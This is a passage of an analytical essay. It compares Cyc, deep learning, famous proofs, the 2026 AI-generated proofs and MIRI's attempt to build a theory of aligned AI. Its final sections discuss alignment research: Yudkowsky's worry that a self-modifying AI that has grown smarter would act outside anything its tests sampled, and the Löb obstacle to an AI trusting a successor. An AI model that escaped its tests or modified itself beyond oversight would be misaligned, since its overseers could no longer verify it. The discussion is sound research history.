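The project fell far short of that. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the total at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. Liu (2025), in *Cyc*, gives about 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million. Comparing the 2,000 person-years with the original estimate of 150 is not quite fair, because the team changed its task. It largely stopped encoding encyclopaedia articles and concentrated on what their writers assumed every reader knew, which was a much bigger job. But estimating the wrong task is a common planning error, and the forecasts Lenat made after the change also failed.

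The work was slow because people checked every assertion. A Cyc employee would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows that the wet head is the horse's and not the barn's. The employee then wrote down that horses have heads and barns don't, and made the rule as general as possible without making it false. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally reduced total output, because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting got longer. This agrees with Yudkowsky's doubts about adding people, but keeping the team small did not solve the problem either.

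The team also had trouble getting Cyc to reason with its stored knowledge. Lenat wanted a logic as expressive as English, so that Cyc could represent what one person believes about another's plans. No known general method reasons quickly in such a logic. The team eventually wrote more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning programs, for tasks such as solving quadratic equations and balancing chemical equations, and kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat admits in a footnote that they switched the prover off after it timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

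### What Cyc delivered

The consortium spun Cyc off as a company, Cycorp, in 1994, and MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* reports that the company's first substantial government contract came two years later. In 2016 Lenat described Cyc as more or less done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors would type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get candidates for a clinical study, with reasons. This was useful, but ordinary expert systems and databases could do much of it. Cycorp stayed in business for decades, which few AI companies of its age have done.

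People who wrote about Cyc after Lenat's death mostly admired him but disagreed about the project. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Liu is much harsher, concluding that Cyc failed, that Cycorp's secrecy made the failure worse, and that there is still "no evidence of its general intelligence".

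Cyc's defenders, including Lenat and Marcus, reply that Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the origin of every fact, which large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, cannot do. Lenat and Marcus propose combining the two. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) also asks for a new, explicit store of common sense. Traceable reasoning is an advantage, but many of the mistakes Lenat and Marcus cite, such as ChatGPT's failure to tell whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*, were made by models from 2023.

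The success of language models also contradicts Cyc's premise. Lenat thought a program needed a large body of handwritten knowledge before it could learn by reading. Language models start with none and pick up a great deal of common sense from ordinary text. *A Community-driven vision* concedes that they do very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world, although the knowledge is mostly implicit.

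### The Canadian programme

A neural network usually learns by backpropagation. The program compares the network's answer with the right one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986. By the late 1990s a system that LeCun and his colleagues designed was reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States.

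Most machine learning researchers still preferred other methods to neural networks. Support vector machines, for example, separate two categories with the boundary that has the widest margin. They were easier to train and had mathematical guarantees. Networks with many layers often trained badly because the error signal tends to shrink or explode as it passes back through the layers.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was one of the few organisations willing to pay for neural network research. In 2004, Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years (CIFAR, 2024). The group wanted to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build computers that learn in similar ways. Hinton told CIFAR that he had come to Canada in 1987 partly because the institute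 offered him a fellowship.

The programme brought together a few dozen researchers at most, and CIFAR gave it about $10 million over ten years, enough for regular meetings and some research time. The members' universities and other funders paid for most of the rest, so the figure is not directly comparable with the $200 million spent on Cyc, which covered nearly all of that project's costs.

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to prepare a deep network, one with many layers, by training one layer at a time before adjusting the whole network. Each layer learned to reproduce the patterns of activity in the layer below, and so came to respond to features that often occur together, such as the parts of a pen stroke. Most of this step, called pre-training, needs no labelled examples. Their network misread 1.25 percent of a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits,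 compared with 1.4 percent for a support vector machine and about 1.5 percent for an ordinary network.

The improvement was small, and LeCun's specialised networks had already done better than those three programs, none of which had any built-in knowledge of images. But the result persuaded more people that deep networks could be trained. Bengio's and LeCun's groups published related methods within about a year.

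### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Two of Hinton's students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, worked with him on an entry for the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs had to label photographs from 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The Toronto network's guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the photographs. The second-best entry, which relied on hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2 percent, and the previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8 percent. Within about two years, nearly all the serious entrants were using deep networks.

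The Toronto network used the design LeCun had developed, in which the same small detector scans the whole image. It did not use the unsupervised pre-training of 2006. Backpropagation was sufficient with enough labelled images, units that weakened the error signal less, and dropout, which discouraged memorising. The 2006 result therefore helped mostly by drawing people back to the subject.

Other people supplied the data and the processors. Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton and Stanford had collected more than 14 million images from the web and paid tens of thousands of online workers to sort them. The contest used about 1.2 million of these for training. Krizhevsky trained the network's 60 million weights in five or six days on two Nvidia graphics cards, which were cheap because so many people bought them for video games. Even if Hinton had known the full method in 1990, he would have had to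 wait years for a computer that could run it.

The Toronto group was small and dedicated, and its result changed the work of a much larger field that had the same goal. But the group's lead over other neural network researchers was short. In 2011 a team in Lugano, Switzerland, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, had used similar networks on graphics cards to beat human volunteers at recognising traffic signs. Someone else would probably have won ImageNet this way within a year or two.

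In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber also accuses LeCun, Bengio and Hinton of citing one another heavily while neglecting the people who invented many of the methods. He has a stake in who gets the credit, but so does CIFAR, whose account puts its own programme at the centre. If he is even partly right, the successful group was a scattered minority of neural network researchers in several countries, and the Canadian programme was one well-organised part of it.

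### What an observer in 2005 could have known

Persistence alone does not explain the success of neural networks, although people often tell the story that way. A funder choosing by determination in 2005 would have had no reason to prefer Hinton to Lenat, who worked on Cyc for 39 years in all, with a clearer plan and a larger staff.

*Douglas B. Lenat* (Erdem, 2023) quotes Lenat asking how many people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". Most projects with those odds fail, so Cyc's failure doesn't show that he was wrong to try. It also doesn't show that his estimate was right, because a project with one chance in a thousand would most likely have failed too.

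An observer in 2005 had some better evidence for judging the two groups than their determination. Neural network researchers competed on public tests such as recognizing handwritten digits, and anyone could download the digits and compare error rates. Cyc had no comparable record on public tests, and few outsiders used it. Lenat had expected Cyc to be learning by itself in the mid-1990s, but in 2005 people were still entering knowledge by hand. But neural networks had also disappointed people, first in the 1960s and again in the 1990s.

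Costs were probably the most useful clue. Cyc depended on skilled labour, which was not getting cheaper, and the program had not taken over the work of adding to its own knowledge, as its developers had hoped. Neural networks needed computing power and examples. Chip makers were making computing power cheaper every year, and people were putting more and more examples on the web for reasons unrelated to AI. An observer could reasonably have asked what each method would do with a thousand times more of the resources it needed, and who would provide them.

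This evidence is easier to pick out now that the outcome is known, and it also fits some approaches that lost. Support vector machines did about as well as neural networks on the digits, had better theory behind them, and would also benefit from cheaper computers. In 2005 an observer could have predicted with some confidence that Cyc would fail, but would probably have expected support vector machines to win out over neural networks.

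### A method without a theory

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that removing any of their network's middle layers made it less accurate. They did not know why depth helped so much, or why the network worked well on photographs outside its training data. They had reached a capability before a larger field did, but without a foundational theory of learning. The CIFAR programme had also hoped to learn how the brain works, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain uses anything like backpropagation.

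The success of large networks is puzzling because older theory implied that they should fail. A model with more adjustable numbers than training examples can simply memorise the examples, and classical theory then guarantees almost nothing about its performance on new ones. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. The same networks do well on new images when the labels are real. So a network's capacity to memorise cannot explain its success, which must also depend on the data and on which of the many possible solutions training finds.

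Researchers disagree about how deep this puzzle is. In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that deep learning is less mysterious than its reputation suggests. He said that other kinds of model behave in similar ways, and that existing theory can explain much of it if one assumes that networks are flexible but tend toward simple solutions. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that this tendency probably matters, but point out that theorists have described it precisely only in very special settings.

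Simon and colleagues are optimists, as their title suggests, yet they write that "we have no unified scientific framework" to explain why networks work so well. Practitioners still find most of their methods by trial and error. The existing theory is fragmentary. One useful part concerns the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. In a standard network, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so engineers would have to search for it again on each expensive large model. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to rescale the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Their theory describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well on real ones.

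Other basic questions are open. A network's error falls along a curve called a power law as its size, data and computing power grow, but nobody can calculate from first principles how steep the curve will be. Theorists also don't know why the training algorithms used for language models beat simpler ones. They can solve some simplified networks exactly. Deep linear networks have complicated training but can learn only straight-line relationships, while another type can learn curved relationships but has simple training. No general solvable model combines complicated training with curved relationships, as real networks do.

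Researchers are still proposing answers. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) appeared in May. In October, *Neural Expansion* (2026) offered another unified mechanism, and *Deep lifts* (2026) argued that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer". The survey *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the theory as "plural rather than unified by a single theorem". The number of candidates in one year suggests that the field had not already accepted one.

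Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that able people have looked for this theory for decades without finding it. They argue that major sciences usually took decades too, that engineers had steam engines before physicists had thermodynamics, and that the field now has many more people and can run cheap experiments. They think theorists can solve the ten main open problems they list within the next decade. That seems possible, especially with help from AI systems, but companies already build and sell very capable networks without the theory.

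## Famous conjectures: lone provers and the AI proofs of 2026

A conjecture is a precise statement that many mathematicians believe but nobody has proved. Mathematicians know what would settle it, whereas theorists of deep learning disagree about what a finished theory would look like. Anyone may try to prove a conjecture, and the date of the first correct proof is usually clear, so conjectures give the best record of who finished first. They are weaker evidence about foundational theory, because a proof can settle a famous question without giving other people much to build on.

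### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat noted in the margin of a book that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. He left no general proof, and for three centuries mathematicians could prove only particular cases. The eventual proof used elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ − x. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, from the 1950s, linked every elliptic curve with rational coefficients to a modular form. A modular form is a highly symmetric function, and the one linked to a curve encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has when one keeps only remainders after division by a prime.

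In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey pointed out that a counterexample to Fermat, aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, would give a very odd elliptic curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

He suspected that no modular form could match it. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what would confirm this, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in 1986. After that, a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture for semistable curves, a large class, would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

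Andrew Wiles, a number theorist at Princeton, heard about Ribet's result that summer. He dropped his other research and worked on the problem for seven years, telling almost nobody. Most specialists thought the conjecture was out of reach, so he had few competitors. He announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. While checking the manuscript, his colleague Nicholas Katz asked about a step meant to limit the size of an algebraic object, and Wiles found he could not justify it. He brought in a former student, Richard Taylor, and for months they failed to close the gap. In September 1994 Wiles saw an approach he had abandoned three years earlier would work if he combined it with what he had learned from the failed one. The proof appeared in 1995 as two papers, one of them joint with Taylor.

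Wiles's method for matching curves with modular forms has many uses, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem itself. By 2001, Taylor and three others had extended the method to all elliptic curves with rational coefficients.

### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 whether a finite three-dimensional space without an edge must be a sphere, up to stretching, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 1982 Richard Hamilton proposed a way to attack such questions, called Ricci flow:

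∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g is the metric tensor and Ric(g) is its Ricci curvature. The equation makes positively curved regions shrink and negatively curved ones expand, so curvature tends to even out, much as heat does. Hamilton proved that a space whose Ricci curvature is positive everywhere becomes perfectly round. In other spaces, thin necks can pinch off before that happens. Hamilton planned to cut the necks, cap the ends and restart the flow, but he could not rule out some worse kinds of pinching.

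Between November 2002 and July 2003, Grigori Perelman, in St Petersburg, posted three papers that solved this problem. He found a quantity that never decreases during the flow and used it to rule out the troublesome cases. He also showed that only finitely many cuts are needed in any finite time. By his own account, he had written to Hamilton in 1996 hoping to collaborate and got no answer, so he worked alone. Several teams then spent about three years writing out the details. Perelman turned down a million-dollar prize in 2010 and said that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own.

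Wiles and Perelman each did the last and hardest part of a job that others had started. Counting Wiles as a group of one leaves out Frey, Serre and Ribet, who made Fermat's problem approachable, and Perelman's proof depended even more on Hamilton's work. The approach was public in both cases, and the two men were ahead mostly of people who could have pursued it but chose not to, rather than of a large organised effort.

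### How long famous conjectures stay open

Two successes alone don't give a success rate, but conjectures are easier to count than research groups because people write them down. In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if no longer open, resolved. It updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* presents the results as a survival curve, using the Kaplan–Meier estimate from medical research. For each age at which a conjecture was resolved, this method takes the conjectures that were still open at that age and calculates the share that remained open afterward. It then multiplies these shares together. The method also uses unsolved conjectures, counting each as open up to its present age.

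The curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of about 100 years. An open conjecture of any age therefore has roughly a 0.7 percent chance of being solved in a given year, and about 7 percent in a decade. The Poincaré conjecture stayed open for 99 years, which is typical. Only about one in twelve should last as long as Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 358 years. The 7 percent figure covers a proof by anyone, so the estimate for a particular group finding one within ten years should start much lower.

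AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort the figures. Wikipedia's editors list conjectures that people remember. A conjecture proved within a year or two may never become famous, which would make the half-life look too long. Open conjectures that everyone has lost interest in are also missing, which makes it look too short. The data end in 2020, before AI systems could prove anything of this kind.

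### The AI proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof. On 6 October the company released hundreds of results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts 372 in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706. Most came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Some came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

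OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and formalised the proof in Lean the next day. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that waves can focus extremely sharply only for very short times, so they are usually much less concentrated. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle in all directions. OpenAI calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

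Much smaller organisations had successes too. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials that take n bits as input and give a number between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies appreciably over random inputs, then some bit has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), however large n is. (A bit's influence is roughly how much flipping it changes the value.) Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that he cared about the conjecture because he and Andris Ambainis had shown that it rules out very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most inputs.

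The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on 6 November. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system found the proof while running copies of a non-public Anthropic model. David Turturean led the work on the system, which reached a complete proof on the third day of the run, as reported in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). Four researchers who had earlier proved a special case are now writing a shorter account for other mathematicians.

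On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, working without a company's backing, published a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had known a method with that expected running time since the 1990s, but it relies on random choices. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is sold to the public. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Aaronson (2026) reported the result in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, along with several others from the same few days.

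Axiom Math, another startup, formalized a theorem that people had already proved, the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote its proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) identifies the system as the company's own AxiomProver.

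The work revealed 34 notable departures from the published record, including a false step in a 1986 argument. Anthropic had done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days in August. The people involved wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. With such a tool, Wiles would probably have found the gap in his proof before he announced it.

### Six weeks to the Riemann hypothesis

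The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. In August, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, Anthropic reported. One of OpenAI's October results then showed that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 from the line (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance is less than 1/2.

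Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, started from another OpenAI result of the same day and worked with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's statement at length and gives a timeline that ends on 16 November. Four days later Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day, once several independent checking programs had accepted it. The volunteers also confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is the standard formal statement of the hypothesis.

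Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 940-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it hours after Alpöge's announcement, and readers using AI models soon reported problems in it.

Almost nobody had expected a proof so early. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted one.

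### What "small" means when the model cost billions

By headcount, these are among the smallest groups ever to settle major problems. Running the models can also be cheap. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding ten earlier solutions took about $2,000 of computation at its public prices. But the models cost billions of dollars to build, and the companies that built them have thousands of employees. Alpöge's group was enormous if it includes everyone whose work went into the proof.

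Wiles also relied on the work of thousands of people through the mathematical literature, but his rivals had equal access to it and nobody could take it away from him. A company that owns a model, by contrast, can keep the best version to itself, choose who else may use it, and run it on the same problem. PSI and Alpöge both depended on Anthropic in this way. Khanna and his colleagues were independent because they used a model that anyone could buy. But any other group could have asked it the same question, so their lead was probably a matter of months.

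The race to solve the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came closest to a contest between a small group and a large one. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite speed in finite time. About a year earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had begun working with Alpöge on a promising approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, using Anthropic's models. On 15 August they solved the problem for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, Scientific American reports. In September OpenAI solved it for Navier–Stokes, with 10,000 agents running a non-public model, according to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on 20 November. They had chosen the right approach and had a year's start, but OpenAI had far more computing power and finished two months before them.

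Leads between the large companies are short too. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The two proofs give different numerical bounds, so this looks like an independent multiple discovery. But OpenAI may have had its proof ready and published it in response, so we can't tell from the release dates when either company found its proof.

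People's contributions seem to vary a great deal. Alpöge gave Claude months of expert guidance, while Khanna and his colleagues reported "minimal human intellectual intervention". Failures are also missing from the record, as they were from the lists of famous small groups. In April, when the successes were still modest, Tao described them as scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures" (Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)). The $2,000 estimate covers ten problems that the model solved and doesn't show how many others it tried.

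### Proving a statement and finding a concept

Claude Shannon made a new subject possible by defining information, which is a different task from proving a conjecture that someone else has already made precise. The two tasks can overlap, as when Turing needed a definition of computation to answer Hilbert's decision problem. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

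So far most of the evidence suggests that the AI proofs connect existing ideas in new ways. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October result on the zeros of the zeta function needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

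The proofs show some signs of invention. The key to local smoothing was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*). Axiom's project produced a new theorem about groups that repaired the faulty 1986 argument. James Maynard, a leading expert on prime numbers, told Scientific American that Claude's August result seemed to contain a real new idea (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*).

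Alpöge's own example is the most detailed. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His argument uses a function that vanishes many times over at the same points. Mathematicians detect these repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge wanted to imitate the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of length √X to study the primes up to X, with each lift standing in for one repetition. Alpöge chose the setting and the two ideas to combine, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me" near the end.

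Each of these inventions served a fixed goal, and a computer could confirm that it worked. But no program can confirm that a definition is the right one for a subject that does not exist yet, which limits what the 2026 proofs imply about AI speeding up alignment theory. People have also barely begun to understand the proofs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that still relies on thirteen statements Rubinstein has not proved in ordinary mathematical language. By early December, Alpöge's proof had been public for two weeks, whereas number theorists needed several years to find out how much they could do with Wiles's method.

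## MIRI's attempt to found a theory of aligned AI, 2000 to 2026

When MIRI turned to full-time research in 2013, it wanted a theory of Friendly AI, but part of the job was to work out what that theory should contain. It had no precise statement to work from, as mathematicians do with the Riemann hypothesis. Several people still estimated its chances in writing, years before anyone knew the result. Some of these forecasts came from MIRI's critics, whereas the forecasts for Cyc came from Lenat, who ran that project.

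According to MIRI's strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky looked into this assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and MIRI took up alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in risks from AI, so its main research effort ran from 2013 to about 2020.

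### Yudkowsky and Shulman on the odds

In the 2013 thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky compared research to pulling on a rope. He wrote that one more person adds little to a rope that many others are pulling, but "this is not a well-tugged rope". He thought people rated MIRI's chances low partly because the problem was so important, but that no law of nature makes important things difficult. A commenter answered that progress was different from success, because getting 80 percent of the way to a theory would be worth nothing if someone else's dangerous AI came first.

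Yudkowsky would not put a number on Friendly AI's chance of success. He knew of no even-handed rule that made the chance tiny without also ruling out the success of Google, Apple or several unlikely things he had done himself. As his favourite example, he asked what odds anyone would have given him, four years earlier, of writing the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction on the internet and using it to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. He thought reference classes cast "a uniform fog" over possible and impossible feats, making them hard to tell apart.

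Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, disagreed. He said an outside view can include a great deal of detail about particular people. Before Facebook existed, he had rated Mark Zuckerberg above everyone else he knew as a potential entrepreneur, because of Zuckerberg's intelligence, ambition and record. Shulman wanted similar evidence about MIRI. MIRI's plan required a small team to make more basic discoveries than any team before it, reliably and in a limited time, and then to combine them into a safe AI before the rest of the world built a dangerous one.

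Yudkowsky asked Shulman what first achievement would change his mind. Shulman's answer was two advances in AI as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks, as judged by people like Google's Peter Norvig. (Pearl's networks are diagrams of what influences what, which let a program reason efficiently with probabilities.) These would make him "stop complaining" and would strongly suggest that MIRI could out-produce the rest of the AI field, but he still would not expect MIRI to succeed. He thought that even a team as productive as von Neumann, Turing, Pearl or Einstein would not have a high probability of finishing the job.

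Shulman also suggested that independent AI researchers could make a blind comparison between the output of MIRI's workshops and that of people with similar or better credentials. Yudkowsky called academics terrible judges of anything short of overwhelming evidence, and did not particularly expect to satisfy them "before the end of the world". He may have been right that they would be slow to see the value of unfamiliar work. But Hilbert's group believed for years in a proof that did not work, and a group that accepts no outside judge is even less likely to notice such a mistake.

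Shulman still thought MIRI was worth funding. He pointed out that donors are right to support laboratories working on a malaria vaccine, even though most of them will not invent one. He believed MIRI had lowered the risk from AI, though by less than ten percentage points. He also questioned the timing, asking whether, if the year were 1960, it would be better to have ten clever people work on Friendly AI until 1980 or to have a billion dollars and a large supporting movement starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both the early work and the later support.

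### Three sceptics in October 2013

That October, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arranged a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. He brought two scientists, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), records Yudkowsky summarising the mission as, civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". He said he had never had much hope that showing a set of results to a careless AI project thirty years later would make its system safe. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start, whether or not they worked at MIRI.

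Steinhardt had three objections. He did not agree that AI researchers generally saw reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also doubted that safety had to be built in from the start, because he thought more technical work on safety would let people add it later.

Amodei asked Yudkowsky to suppose that Google used statistical methods to build a good vision system, and that nobody could follow exactly what it did inside. Would an AI containing it be dangerous? Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to include such a part if its learning algorithm was well understood, because it would only form beliefs about what was in front of it. He worried about parts that choose actions, above all actions that change the AI's own code. Testing would not reassure him about those parts. Good test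 results would lead him to trust an AI under the same conditions, but an AI that had become far more intelligent would be in a situation that no test had sampled.

Both men imagined learned parts inside a system whose overall structure somebody had designed. In today's leading models, nearly everything that matters is learned, including how the model selects actions. Yudkowsky's worry about untested situations still applies to these models, but his remedy required a designed structure to build the theory into.

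### What Dewey's percentages referred to

In 2017 Daniel Dewey put numbers on some of these doubts. He led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had grown out of GiveWell. He was assessing what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe from first principles how an AI should reason and make decisions. His often-quoted figures of 25 and 75 percent, both of which he marked with a question mark, are easy to misread:

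- 25 percent was his credence that this research would be applicable to early advanced AI systems.
- 75 percent was his credence that other alignment research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

Dewey gave about a 20 percent chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and relatively little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent after allowing for the other research. Both estimates assume that the theory gets finished, so neither is a forecast of MIRI's success. For example, someone who gave MIRI a one-in-five chance of finishing the theory would use the lower estimate to get an overall chance of about 2 percent.

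Dewey's main reason was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design a real system or correct its faults. The best-developed example, AIXI, defines an ideal agent that no computer can run, and it had apparently inspired a few researchers but given them no working methods. He went no lower than 10 percent because MIRI's staff were much more hopeful, and he respected their judgement about AI risk. He wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size.

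His doubt that the theory would apply to advanced AI looks right so far. He thought it was most likely to apply if advanced AI did not resemble the machine learning of 2017, and the strongest systems of 2026 are still neural networks.

### The 2014 agenda and the problem of self-trust

MIRI set out its programme in a technical agenda in 2014. It later named the subject agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should believe, decide and change itself. The main problems were how an AI should reason about a world that includes it, make decisions when other agents can predict or copy it, and handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how it could trust a successor more capable than itself. MIRI wanted to know what a good answer would look like even with unlimited computing power, and left efficiency for later.

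One example of the work is the problem of trusting a successor. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved, in some formal system F, that the action is safe. It is considering building a smarter successor that will follow the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't predict what a smarter system will think of. It needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves is true, so it must be able to prove "if F proves A, then A" for every statement A.

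The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible for any consistent system of the usual kind. F can prove "if F proves A, then A" only when F can already prove A. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A".
2. Add "A is false" to F as a new axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that F does not prove A.
3. If F does not prove A, then adding "A is false" cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves that it is itself consistent.
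4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So "A is false" does contradict F, which means that F proves A.

The AI could therefore trust its successor only about statements the AI had already proved, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer one. It could trust a successor that used a weaker system than F, but each later successor would need a still weaker system, and after enough generations the system could prove little. MIRI's researchers found several partial solutions, but none satisfied them.

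No practical AI waits for a proof before it acts, and people trust their own future reasoning fairly well without proving it sound. Both facts suggested looking for a theory of self-trust based on probability rather than proof, but there was no good theory of probability for mathematical statements.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory handles ignorance about the world, such as how a coin has landed, but not ignorance about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that fact follows logically from "1 + 1 = 2", as it does from any other statement. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even without having worked it out.

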